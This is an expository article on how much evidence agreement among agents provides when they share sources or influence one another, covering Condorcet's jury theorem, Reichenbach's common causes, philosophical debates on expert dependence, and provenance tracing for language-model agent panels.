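# Agreement among agents that share sources or influence one another

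## What agreement shows when agents are independent

When several people, instruments or computer programs reach the same factual conclusion, most observers take their agreement as evidence that the conclusion is true. A court looks for a second witness, and a doctor who doubts a test result orders another test. The strength of this evidence depends on how the agreement came about. Five witnesses to a crash provide five observations if each of them saw it, but only one if four of them heard about it from the fifth. Philosophers and statisticians have long studied this difference, which they call independence, and language model researchers have recently begun to study it too.

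An *agent* is anything that forms a belief and reports it, such as a person, a sensor, or a language model working on a task. A *report* is what an agent states about the question, with or without reasons. An *evidence root* is an original observation, document or dataset from which one or more reports derive. Together, the witness who saw the crash and those who relied on hearsay gave five reports with one evidence root.

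### Conditional independence and the multiplication of odds

Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier will default on its debts, and initially puts the chance at 50%. Two agents investigate. Each is right 70% of the time, flagging 70 of every 100 suppliers that will default and wrongly flagging 30 of every 100 that won't. Both agents say the supplier will default.

Among 1,000 such suppliers, 500 will default. The first agent flags 350 of those 500, and the second flags 70% of the 350, which is 245. Among the 500 sound suppliers, the first agent wrongly flags 150, and the second wrongly flags 30% of these, which is 45. The agents therefore agree on default in 290 cases and are right in 245 of them, so the new probability of default is 84.5%.

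That calculation depends on taking 70% of the 350 and 30% of the 150, and both steps assume that the second agent is no more likely to make a mistake on a supplier when the first agent has made one. This assumption is called *conditional independence*. It means that once you know the truth about a supplier, learning one agent's report doesn't help you predict another's.

The word "conditional" is needed because competent agents' reports are correlated as long as the truth is unknown. In the example, the chance that the second agent says "default" starts at 50% and rises to 58% once the first agent has said so. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, make the same point about jurors. One competent juror's "guilty" raises the probability that the defendant is guilty, and so the probability that the next juror says "guilty" too. Frequent agreement is therefore not suspicious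 in itself, since competent agents responding to the same fact should agree often.

Odds make the arithmetic shorter. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 75% to odds of 3. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

odds after the report = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false).

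The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. For an agent that is right with probability *p* in either case, it equals *p*/(1 − *p*), here 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Under conditional independence the ratios multiply, so two agreeing agents turn odds of 1 into 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.44, which is a probability of 84.5%, as before. A third agreeing agent would multiply the odds by 7/3 again, and a dissenter would divide them by 7/3.

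It follows that only the margin matters. If *h* agents say yes and *k* say no, the odds that yes is correct change by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*)) to the power *h* − *k*, whatever the size of the group. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, points out that a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 for guilt therefore gives stronger evidence than a jury of 12 that votes 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. Most people would trust the unanimous jury more, with good reason. If 1,000 independent jurors were each right 70% of the time, about 700 of them should reach the correct verdict, so a split of 507 to 493 is almost impossible whether the defendant is guilty or not. Anyone who saw such a split should doubt the 70% or the independence, both of which the formula assumes, before trusting the result.

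The result also depends on the probability of default before any agent reports, which Condorcet's eighteenth-century version of the formula left out and List restores. If one in twenty such suppliers defaults, two agreeing agents raise the probability from 5% to about 22%, far below 84.5%. Describing an agent as "right 70% of the time" is also incomplete. An agent that flags 90% of defaulting suppliers and 50% of sound ones is right 70% of the time when half the suppliers default, and its warning multiplies the odds of default by 1.8. An agent that flags 50% of defaulting suppliers and 10% of sound ones has the same accuracy on that mix, but its warning multiplies the odds by 5.

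### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about agreement among independent agents is a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that decides by majority between two alternatives, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, then the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties). For example, if each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time, a majority of five 83.7% and a majority of eleven 92.2%.

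The 83.7% describes five agents before anyone has seen their votes. List separates this from the probability that a particular verdict is right once the votes are in, which varies a good deal with the split. For five independent agents and a starting probability of 50%:

| Split | How often it occurs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 98.6% |
| 4 to 1 | 39% | 92.7% |
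| 3 to 2 | 44% | 70.0% |

Among independent agents, a three-to-two majority is exactly as strong evidence as a single agent's answer. Unanimity is far stronger evidence, so wrongly assuming the agents are independent does the most harm when they all agree.

Of the two premises, competence determines only whether larger majorities do better or worse, and they do worse if each member is right less than half the time. The improvement with size comes from independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to repeated tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones comes closer to 70% and is less likely to fall below half. If everyone instead reads off the result of a single toss, each member is still right 70% of the time, so the competence premise holds, but a majority of five thousand members is also right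 only 70% of the time. Similarly, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a group whose members mostly follow one opinion leader, in which the majority is no wiser than the leader. Panels of language models fall between full independence and a single shared vote. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent votes.

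### Common causes and screening off

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that agents who never communicate are not necessarily independent. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another's votes, but voters who all heard the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the general account in *The Direction of Time*, published in 1956 after his death. One of his examples, quoted in Hofer-Szabó's *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, is a room in which both lamps go out at once. Anyone would look for a blown fuse before concluding that both bulbs had burned out at the same moment. Reichenbach's *common cause principle* generalises this reasoning. If two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then some earlier event is a cause of both. The earlier event makes each of them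 more probable and accounts for the whole correlation, since the two events are independent both among the cases where it happened and among the cases where it did not. Reichenbach called this *screening off*.

Another of his examples is a travelling theatre troupe, for which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3% because they eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is bad, and then each falls ill with probability 0.8, against 0.1 on other nights. For someone who knows nothing about the food, learning that the leading man is ill raises the leading lady's chance of illness from 17% to about 43%. For someone who already knows that the food was bad,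 her chance is 80% whether he is ill or not, because the state of the food screens off his illness from hers.

The reports of competent agents have a common cause, the truth. Conditional independence means that the truth screens the reports off from one another, so that once the truth is given, one report provides no further information about the others. Dietrich and Spiekermann use causal diagrams to show that this holds if no agent's opinion causes another's and the truth is the only cause the opinions share. It can therefore fail when one agent influences another or when the opinions share some other cause.

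In the first, arrows run from one source to both agent A and agent B. The source is a *hidden common cause*, which means that it influences the reports of several agents but isn't visible in them. Two analysts who rely on the same faulty document will make the same error even if they have never met. A common cause doesn't have to be evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine that sunny weather makes jurors more lenient. Then, even when the defendant is innocent, if one juror votes "innocent", another is more likely to do so too.

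In the second structure, an arrow runs from agent A to agent B. The arrow represents *interference*, where one agent's report changes what another believes or reports. B may copy A, or lean towards A's conclusion after reading it.

With a hidden common cause, someone who learns the state of the source, for instance that a shared document contains a particular error, can treat the remaining differences between the agents as independent. Knowing only that the agents used the same document is not enough, because their errors still depend on whether the document was sound. If the agents share two sources, holding one fixed leaves the correlation that comes from the other. With interference, A still influences B even when every shared source is known.

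Philosophers dispute how widely Reichenbach's principle applies. Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process yields a useful chemical with probability 0.8, purely by chance, and releases a pollutant exactly when it yields the chemical. The process is a common cause of both products, yet they remain correlated even given that the process ran. Clark Glymour replied that nobody has found such a factory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats most such cases as questions about the principle's scope. For documents and datasets that people have read, the ordinary version is a reasonable working assumption.

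When their shared source is misleading, however, agents who are right 70% of the time overall may be wrong most of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a jury theorem for a simple case in which agents are right with probability *p* > 1/2 on easy problems and 1 − *p* on hard ones, where the evidence misleads. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the share of problems that are easy. If a type of document misleads its readers in one case out of five, the majority's accuracy stays below 80% however many readers there are.

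### Language-model agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next, and it writes by repeating that step. Developers set the model's internal numerical values using a large body of text, called its *training data*. The first and broadest round of training produces a *base model*, which developers then adjust so that it follows instructions. A *language-model agent* is a language model with instructions and tools, such as a search engine or a company database, that let it carry out a task in several steps. *Retrieval* means fetching documents and adding them to the model's input.

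Two agents with different names and instructions may still have a hidden common cause for their agreement. They may run on the same base model, or on base models whose training data overlap, and they may retrieve the same document. One agent can also interfere with another whenever its output becomes part of the other's input, and developers often build teams of agents this way.

### Five agents and one supplier

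The company from the earlier example now puts its question to five agents. Each is right 70% of the time on such questions, whether or not the supplier in question will default, and the starting probability is again 50%. All five say that the supplier will default. They reached that answer from the following material:

- Agents 1, 2 and 3 read the same credit report.
- Agent 4 read bank payment data, which show how promptly the supplier has been paying its bills.
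- Agent 5 read only agent 1's summary.

*Naive aggregation* means combining reports as if they were conditionally independent. Here it multiplies the starting odds of 1 by 7/3 five times, giving (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. A manager given that figure would probably start looking for another supplier the same day.

The multiplication is correct, and each agent is as accurate as the company believes, but the agents are not independent, for both of the reasons described above. The credit report is a common cause of the conclusions of agents 1, 2 and 3, and it is hidden from a manager who sees only the five verdicts. Agent 1's summary also influenced agent 5. The five verdicts therefore rest on only two separate sources of evidence. If the credit report confused this supplier with another firm of a similar name, the error could reach agents 1, 2 and 3 directly and agent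 5 through the summary, and only agent 4 would have separate grounds for its answer.

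## How much a second agent adds when it shares a source

In the supplier example, agent 5 read only agent 1's summary and reached the same conclusion. A manager who already has agent 1's verdict must decide whether to give agent 5's any additional weight. Philosophers have debated such cases since 2001, usually about human experts, and much of the debate concerns why the follower agrees.

### Followers who repeat their source

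Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Because they share all the guru's opinions, the followers are right exactly as often as the guru, but even a thousand of them seem to add nothing to the guru's word. Goldman uses the example to challenge the idea that, when two experts disagree, a novice should side with the one who has far more supporters, as long as each supporter is somewhat reliable.

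Bayes' theorem explains why. Let X be the guru's belief in some claim and Y a follower's belief in it, and read the vertical bar as "given". The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

(P(X | true) ÷ P(X | false)) × (P(Y | X, true) ÷ P(Y | X, false)).

The left-hand factor is the weight of the guru's opinion alone, and the right-hand factor is what the follower adds. Once the guru believes the claim, a blind follower will believe it too, whether it is true or false. The right-hand factor is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and the odds don't change. The same holds for a less devoted follower who adopts 80% or 40% of the guru's opinions, as long as the rate is the same for true and false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Followers add weight only if they are more likely to agree with the guru when the guru is right than when the guru is wrong.

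Suppose agent 1 is right 70% of the time, as before, so its verdict gives odds of 7/3. If agent 5 repeats every summary it reads, the probability of default stays at 70%. Now suppose agent 5 checks the reasoning in the summary, catches half of agent 1's mistakes and never rejects a correct conclusion. It is then twice as likely to agree when agent 1 is right as when agent 1 is wrong, so the odds double to 14/3 and the probability rises to 82.4%. Two independent agents would have given 84.5%. A dependent agent that checks well can therefore add almost as much as an independent one. However, agent 5 can catch only the mistakes that show in the summary. It could notice a miscalculated ratio, but not that the credit report describes the wrong firm.

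Goldman describes two ways a second expert's agreement can be useful. The second expert may bypass the first, for instance by running a separate experiment, or may listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first never considered, and find that those objections fail. A novice can't assume that either has happened. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, people may presume that one expert's opinion is independent of another's. Goldman rejects this default because people who work in the same field often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. So a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and less dependent on one another. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary biologists by outnumbering them.

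### Followers who choose whom to follow

In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but he rejects Goldman's general principle and argues that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate, identify this as the assumption that a follower's agreement does not change the probability of the claim once the hearer knows the leader's opinion. But that probability measures what the hearer has reason to believe, and a follower's agreement may give the hearer a reason to trust the leader more. In Coady's example, sensible people who believe a particular meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of meteorologists.

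The supplier case shows how much this can add. Suppose the manager thinks agent 1 is equally likely to be a good analyst, who is right 90% of the time, or a worthless one, who is right 50% of the time. Agent 1's verdict then gives a 70% probability of default, as before. Agent 5 has seen agent 1's earlier work but never looks at the supplier. It adopts the verdicts of 80% of good analysts and 20% of worthless ones. When it adopts agent 1's verdict, the chance that agent 1 is good rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability of default rises from 70% to 82%.

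Coady is therefore right that someone who repeats a verdict without examining it can still provide evidence for it. But the example also satisfies Goldman's condition. Given what the manager knows, agent 5 is about 59% likely to follow agent 1 if agent 1 is right and 30% likely if agent 1 is wrong, because good analysts are right more often and agent 5 tends to follow them. So Goldman's formula still holds, and the mistake is to assume that everyone who copies without checking is a non-discriminating reflector.

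Each further judge of analysts who endorses agent 1 makes it more likely that agent 1 is good, but such endorsements can't raise the probability of default above 90%, the accuracy of a good analyst. They add nothing if the manager already knows agent 1's track record.

Repetition by many people makes a story more credible only if they are more likely to pass on a true story than a false one. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts Coady's argument for scientists but not its extension to rumours. Most climate scientists rely on colleagues for much of what they believe about the climate, but their agreement counts because they are well placed to judge which colleagues do sound work. Coady holds that a rumour, too, usually becomes more credible as it spreads, since people tend not to pass on stories they find implausible. Alexandra replies that people find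 a story plausible when it fits what they already believe, as with the blood libel, a false accusation that spread widely among people in medieval Europe who already hated Jews. Research on workplace rumours, however, has found that they tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time. Colleagues have a stake in the truth, several of them usually know something relevant, and they learn who is unreliable.

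### Agreement that an observer could have predicted

In 2013, Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady and argued that even an opinion that rests completely on someone else's can add support, provided that the follower relies on the source *autonomously*. An autonomous follower assesses the source's reliability, watches for contrary evidence and compares the claim with what she already believes. Alves and Posselt illustrate the idea with two food analysts who disagree about whether a pizza contained gluten. A third analyst, who never saw the sample, sides with the colleague whose work she knows and trusts. In Lackey's view, the third analyst's support counts because the analyst would have withheld it if the finding had clashed with her own knowledge of food analysis. Lackey agrees that blind followers add nothing, but for the different reason that following blindly is irrational, so they aren't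 the equals of the experts they follow. She therefore needs no special principle about dependence to discount them.

Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, describes a case in which millions of people who agree provide no more evidence than one of them would, because they all use the same method. They are rational and well informed, don't copy one another, and may never have met. There are two ways to tell a chicken's sex, by its head movements and by its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person uses head movements and judges a passing chicken to be female. Millions of others use the strut and judge it to be male. An onlooker who knows all this should be undecided, because one of two equally good methods has failed on this chicken and nothing indicates which. Without the dissenter, the onlooker should be 90% confident that the chicken is male, whether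 one person or a million people used the strut.

On Barnett's test, two opinions are completely dependent if an observer who learned one could have predicted the other with certainty. Together, they then provide no more evidence than one alone. To apply the test to Lackey's cases, suppose that a student, Chad, copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad checks Beth's answers and sometimes corrects them, nobody can be sure in advance that the two will match, so a match is informative. If he always checks but never changes anything, a match is certain in advance and adds no evidence.

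The case is harder if Chad considers whether Beth is reliable before copying her answer, but doesn't check the answer itself. An outsider who doesn't know what Chad concluded about Beth can infer from their matching answers that he judged her reliable. If the outsider already knows that Chad trusts Beth, they learn nothing from the match and would be just as confident if Chad had missed the exam. Lackey's examples don't distinguish Chad's good opinion of Beth, which is evidence, from his identical answer, which isn't. The same distinction explains Coady's meteorologist example.

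A second opinion can add nothing to the first even when nobody could have predicted it with certainty. Barnett imagines that Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he gets a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is reliable, Chad is usually right too, and an observer can't be sure what he will write. But someone who already knows Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Similarly, a student who adopts the majority answer of three reliable friends may be more accurate than any of them, but her answer adds nothing for someone who has seen all three of theirs.

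### Information beyond the reports in hand

A criterion that covers all of these cases comes from information theory. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, writes Θ for the truth, R for the reports already in hand and Z for a new report. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The quantity on the left is *conditional mutual information*, the average amount by which learning Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. It is zero when no possible value of Z would change the probabilities of Θ given R. Bara calls a report that adds no information beyond R an "epistemic Sybil", after the Sybil attack on computer networks, in which one participant poses as many.

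The die-rolling student, the guru's followers and the second user of the strut method all fail this test. An endorser who can tell good analysts from bad ones passes it, as long as the hearer is unsure whether the analyst is good. The value of a report always depends on what the hearer already knows. Agent 5's summary of a summary may be worthless to a manager who has heard from agent 1 but quite useful to one who hasn't.

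The criterion also limits what any number of reports from one source can contribute. If several reports Y all derive from the evidence E and from nothing else that bears on the truth, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

Reports based only on the same evidence can't contain any information about the truth that the evidence lacks, because anyone who has the evidence could produce them without consulting the world again. Mathematicians call this the data-processing inequality. A second report may still add to the first, because its reader may get right a part of the document that the first reader overlooked or misread. Lackey makes a similar point about two experts who read the same new book and each bring their own expertise to it.

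Bara points out that a language model asked only to paraphrase a report may use what it learned in training to correct an error in the report. The paraphrase then draws on a second evidence root, the training data, and can contain information that the report did not.

Knowing that two agents are correlated isn't enough to tell how much the second one adds. In 2020, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, other things being equal, a hypothesis is more likely to be true when a more independent group of experts agrees on it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, found that this result depends on the premise that the two groups are equally likely to agree when the hypothesis is true. Dependent experts agree more often overall, so under this premise all of their extra agreement is on false hypotheses. If instead the groups are equally likely to agree when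 the hypothesis is false, the conclusion reverses.

The two 70% agents show how much depends on this. Suppose that dependence adds five percentage points to how often both say "default":

| Where the extra agreement falls | Both say "default" if true | Both say "default" if false | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (independent) | 49% | 9% | 84.5% |
| Only on sound suppliers | 49% | 14% | 77.8% |
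| On both kinds equally | 54% | 14% | 79.4% |
| Only on defaulting suppliers | 54% | 9% | 85.7% |

Barnett describes an extreme case in which dependence helps. Two students are each right five times in six, but their strengths complement each other, and they are never both wrong. They agree less often than independent students of the same ability would, but when they agree, their answer is certain to be correct, compared with a 96% chance for the independent students. A shared source usually has the opposite effect, making its readers right or wrong together depending on whether it is sound, as in the third row of the table.

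### Many readers of the same evidence

Franz Dietrich and Christian List's *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence* (2004) modifies Condorcet's model, in which each vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty. In their model, guilt or innocence influences the evidence presented in court, and the evidence influences the votes. Given the evidence, jurors interpret it independently, and each is more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal juror would, so a large jury almost certainly reaches the ideal juror's verdict. But the evidence can mislead even an ideal juror, so the jury's accuracy has a ceiling, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem about easy and hard problems. Here the ceiling is the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If that probability is lower than "beyond reasonable doubt" requires, no jury can meet the standard, however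 large it is.

Suppose the credit report in the supplier example points to the right conclusion for 80% of suppliers, and each agent interprets it correctly five times in six. An agent is right if it correctly reads a sound report or misreads a misleading one, which happens 0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 1/6 = 70% of the time. Each agent is exactly as accurate as before, but a panel of them is less accurate than a panel of independent agents:

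| Agents | Majority right, agents independent | Majority right, all read one credit report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 77.9% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.7% |
| Without limit | 100% | 80.0% |

Agents 1, 2 and 3 all read the report and all predict default. From even starting odds, naive aggregation would give a 92.7% probability of default. On these figures the correct probability is 79.5%, just under the 80% limit set by the report itself. One agent that could read the report perfectly would give 80%, and adding a hundred more agents would not change that. The three agents' agreement shows that the report points to default, but it is not evidence that the report is sound.

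### Noisy readings of one source

The answer to many questions is a quantity rather than a yes or no, such as a supplier's revenue or the height of a river. Bara's model for these cases gives an exact formula for what each further reader adds. Let Θ be the true quantity. A document gives its value as E = Θ + ε, where the error ε has variance σ². Each of *m* agents reads the document and reports E + η, where η is that agent's own reading error. The reading errors have variance ν² and are independent of one another and of ε. All the errors are normally distributed.

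Because the reports are interchangeable, their average contains everything they say about Θ. Averaging *m* independent reading errors divides their variance by *m*. It does nothing to ε, which every report contains in full. The average therefore misses the truth with variance σ² + ν²/*m*. *Precision* is one divided by variance, so the precision of all the reports together is

1/(σ² + ν²/*m*) = *m*/(ν² + *m*σ²).

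As *m* grows, the combined precision of the reports approaches 1/σ², the precision of the document itself. The amount each new report adds falls roughly as 1/*m*². If each agent had its own document with an independent error, the precision would be *m*/(σ² + ν²), which grows in proportion to *m*. If the agents share a document and read it without error (ν² = 0), they all give the same figure, and every report after the first is redundant.

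The same result gives an *effective number of agents*, the number of independent agents that would carry as much information. One report on its own has variance σ² + ν². Let ρ be the share of that variance that comes from the document, σ²/(σ² + ν²), which is also the correlation between the errors of any two agents. Dividing the precision of all the reports by the precision of one gives

effective number = *m*/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)).

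If ρ is 0, the formula returns *m*, and if ρ is 1, it returns 1. For any value in between, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ. Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people from the same household or town resemble one another. Bara stresses that the formula is exact only when every report is equally accurate, every pair has the same correlation, and the errors are normal. When those conditions fail, how to discount the reports depends on what one knows about the dependence.

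The derivation so far assumes that agents misread the document in unrelated ways. Agents that run on the same language model may well make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two reading errors is γ, averaging removes only the part of the reading error that the agents don't share. The variance of the average becomes

σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/*m*,

and the precision can't exceed 1/(σ² + γν²). Adding agents of the same kind can't remove the γν² term, and giving them different instructions won't remove it either if they still share the error. A different kind of reader might, even with the same document.

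### A test with a language model

Bara tested these predictions in more than 20,000 calls to a small language model of Anthropic's Haiku class. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of companies that Bara had invented so that it could not recall the answers from its training data. When the model was given only a company's name, its estimates were far worse than guessing the average. Each memo gave one business segment's revenue directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter, so the model had to calculate the total. The true revenues varied around 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and each memo's total differed from the truth by a random error with a standard deviation of about 50.

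Bara pooled the reports in two ways, and each produced an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue in 95 cases out of 100. The naive method treated every report as independent, while the other used the formula for a shared source. Bara used 100 companies to set the error variances for both methods, then tested the methods on 300 others.

With one memo per company and one report on it, the naive interval contained the true revenue 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, that fell to 26.3%. The naive method narrows its interval with every report, as if each were a new observation, but additional reports don't reduce the error in the memo. With 32 reports, the method's typical error was about 5.5 times its stated uncertainty. Intervals from the method that allowed for the shared memo contained the true revenue between 85% and 94% of the time.

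To check that the number of reports was not itself the problem, Bara kept it at 16 and varied the number of separate memos behind them, each with its own error:

| Memos behind 16 reports | Naive method | Method allowing for shared memos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 86.0% |
| 16 | 92.7% | 92.7% |

The figures show how often the 95% interval contained the true revenue. When every report had its own memo, the naive assumption was correct and the two methods performed equally well. This is strong evidence that the overconfidence came from counting one memo many times. It also shows that a system needs more than the number of reporting agents to set the width of its interval. Comparing the reports isn't a safe way to get the missing information, because another of Bara's experiments found that similar wording was a poor guide to whether reports shared a source.

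The method that allowed for the shared memo still fell short of 95%, because the model's reading errors were not independent. When the same model read the same memo repeatedly, its errors correlated at 0.719, as Bara estimated on the 100 companies set aside for calibration. Most of the variance in its reading errors was thus common to all the readings of a memo. Together with the error in the memo, this raises the correlation between two reports from 0.33 to about 0.81 and sharply lowers the effective number of agents:

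| Reports on one memo | Effective number if reading errors were independent | Effective number with reading errors correlated at 0.719 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 2.15 | 1.18 |
| 32 | 2.85 | 1.22 |
| Without limit | 3.03 | 1.23 |

The actual errors in the 300 test companies agree with the right-hand column. The variance of the average report fell from 9,177 with one report to 7,510 with 32, a ratio of 1.22. If the reading errors had been independent, the variance should have fallen to 2,678. When Bara added the correlation to the pooling method, the method's intervals contained the true revenue 94.0% to 95.3% of the time, whatever the number of reports. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler method fail, but did not use the 300 test companies to set the correction's values, so its success on them supports it.

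The figure of 0.719 applies to one small model that made frequent arithmetic mistakes on one kind of artificial memo. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes, which would reduce ν², and its remaining mistakes might be more or less strongly correlated. The need to measure the correlation should carry over to other systems, since knowing which document the agents shared was not enough to get the interval right.

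### How unanimity can weaken a case

In the models above, each additional agreeing report adds less than the one before, but it never counts against the conclusion. These models assume that the person weighing the reports knows what the agents share. If that person is unsure whether the reports have a hidden common cause, unanimous agreement is itself a sign of one. *Too Good to Be True* (Lachlan Gunn and colleagues, 2016) showed that even a small chance of such a systematic failure can make additional unanimous evidence reduce confidence. One of its examples is a police line-up in which every witness picks out the same suspect.

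Suppose that agents are independently right 70% of the time, but that there is a 5% chance that some hidden cause makes all of them say "yes" whatever the truth. An instruction in a shared prompt that steers every agent towards one answer would have this effect. The starting probability is 50%. If the claim is true, *n* agents all say yes with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.7ⁿ. If it is false, they do so with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3ⁿ. Bayes' theorem then gives the following figures:

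| Agents, all saying yes | Confidence if certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% risk of a hidden cause | Chance that the hidden cause is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 68% | 10% |
| 3 | 93% | 83% | 22% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 80% | 38% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 61% | 79% |

Confidence peaks at three agents and then falls back towards the 50% at which it started. Among ten independent agents who are each right 70% of the time, about three should be wrong, so all ten would say yes to a true claim only 2.8% of the time. The hidden cause has a 5% chance of being at work, which makes it the more likely explanation of ten yeses, and if it is at work, the ten answers are no evidence about the claim. The fall also follows from Goldman's formula. After four yeses, a fifth is 75% likely if the claim is true and 91% likely if it is false, so hearing it lowers the odds that the claim is true.

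A single dissent can therefore strengthen the majority's case. In this example, nine yeses and one no rule out a hidden cause that makes everyone say yes, and confidence in the claim rises to 99.9%. This figure assumes that the hidden cause always produces a yes. If agents under its influence still said no 2% of the time, confidence would still be much higher after a nine-to-one vote (94%) than after a unanimous yes (62%).

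The direction of the hidden cause also matters. One that could only make every agent say no would leave a unanimous yes as convincing as one from agents known to be independent. The agents' accuracy matters even more. If they were right 99% of the time, independent agents would nearly always agree, so unanimity would be little sign of a hidden cause. With the same 5% risk, confidence would stay between 94% and 95% from one agent to ten. Unanimity is suspicious when the question is hard enough that independent agents would be expected to disagree sometimes.

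## Tracing what the agents have in common

In the supplier example, the company knew what each agent had read. More often, a manager sees only the agents' verdicts and has to find out what they were based on. A report's *provenance* is the record of which sources, tools, models and earlier reports went into it. Drawing this record as a graph, with arrows from original sources to final reports, shows which agents a single error could affect.

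### Drawing the graph

Start from each report and work backwards. List everything the agent took in, then everything that went into each of those items, and continue until you reach evidence roots or the records run out. In Bara's version of the graph, the points can be observations, datasets, documents, searches, models, agents or reports. An arrow from a document to an agent means that the agent had the document's contents available when it formed its view. For the supplier, the graph has three branches:

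- credit report → agents 1, 2 and 3
- agent 1 → summary → agent 5
- bank payment data → agent 4

Following the arrows forward from any point shows which agents an error there could reach. An error in the credit report could reach four agents, but one in the bank data could reach only one. If the credit report is correct but agent 1 misreads it, the mistake can affect agents 1 and 5.

This sketch contains only documents and agents. A fuller one also includes the software that found the documents and the models that read them.

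### Documents, searches and tools

A false statement in a document can mislead everyone who reads it. Before the Iraq war, American intelligence had three reports about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the CIA withdrew all three in April 2003 after concluding that they derived from forged documents. The International Atomic Energy Agency had spotted the forgery as soon as it received copies. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The documents had been available to American officials since October 2002, but for months the CIA's analysts worked from the reports about them. To show this kind of dependence, a record must list the documents behind each report, the version of each, the passages the agent received, and the documents' own sources.

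Agents that search separately may still find the same documents. A search engine ranks the pages in its index, or stored catalogue, that match a query. Five agents with differently worded queries may all get the same page at the top. The index may also lack a page that would have corrected that page, and a list of the documents the agents read wouldn't show the omission. A useful log includes each query, the engine, the date, and the full ranked list of results, including those the agent never opened.

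Tools can spread an error in the same way. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, describe a task in which agents must decide whether to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service shows that nobody is using the copy, although three queries are running. Every agent that consults the service gets the same false reading. An out-of-date cache, which is stored data that saves fetching the original again, can also mislead every agent that reads it. Giving agents separate caches doesn't help if all the caches hold data from the same corrupted database.

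*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical redesign of a battery's cooling plate. Two simulation reports appear to support the new design independently, but both simulations used the same faulty mesh, the grid of small cells into which a simulation divides an object. A record of the job each agent ran and the exact version of every input would reveal the problem. For a cache, the record also needs to include when the software last refreshed it. A message that the simulation finished successfully wouldn't be enough, since a simulation can run without trouble on a mesh of the old design.

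### Instructions, models and training data

Developers often have one agent plan the work and write instructions for the others. If the planner writes "this supplier has missed two payments; assess the risk of default" to five agents, and the supplier has missed none, all five start from the same mistake. Instructions can also bias the answers without containing anything false, for example by asking only for warning signs. The record should include the full text that each agent received, including any standing instructions that the user doesn't see, and the material the planner used to write its instructions.

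Agents that run on the same base model may misread a document in the same way, as Bara's revenue memos showed. Product names don't reliably show which agents share a model, because companies often build their products on another company's model. A log should record the exact model and version behind each answer. Even that may not be enough, because a provider can change a model without notice under the same identifier, as Bara points out.

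Different base models may have learned from the same text, much of which comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages since 2007. A model that absorbed a false claim in training can repeat it without retrieving anything, so its logs will show no source. A complete list of the training data would help, but developers seldom publish one. A partial substitute is to ask each model the question without giving it any documents. If several models already give the answer they later attribute to their sources, their training may be the common cause.

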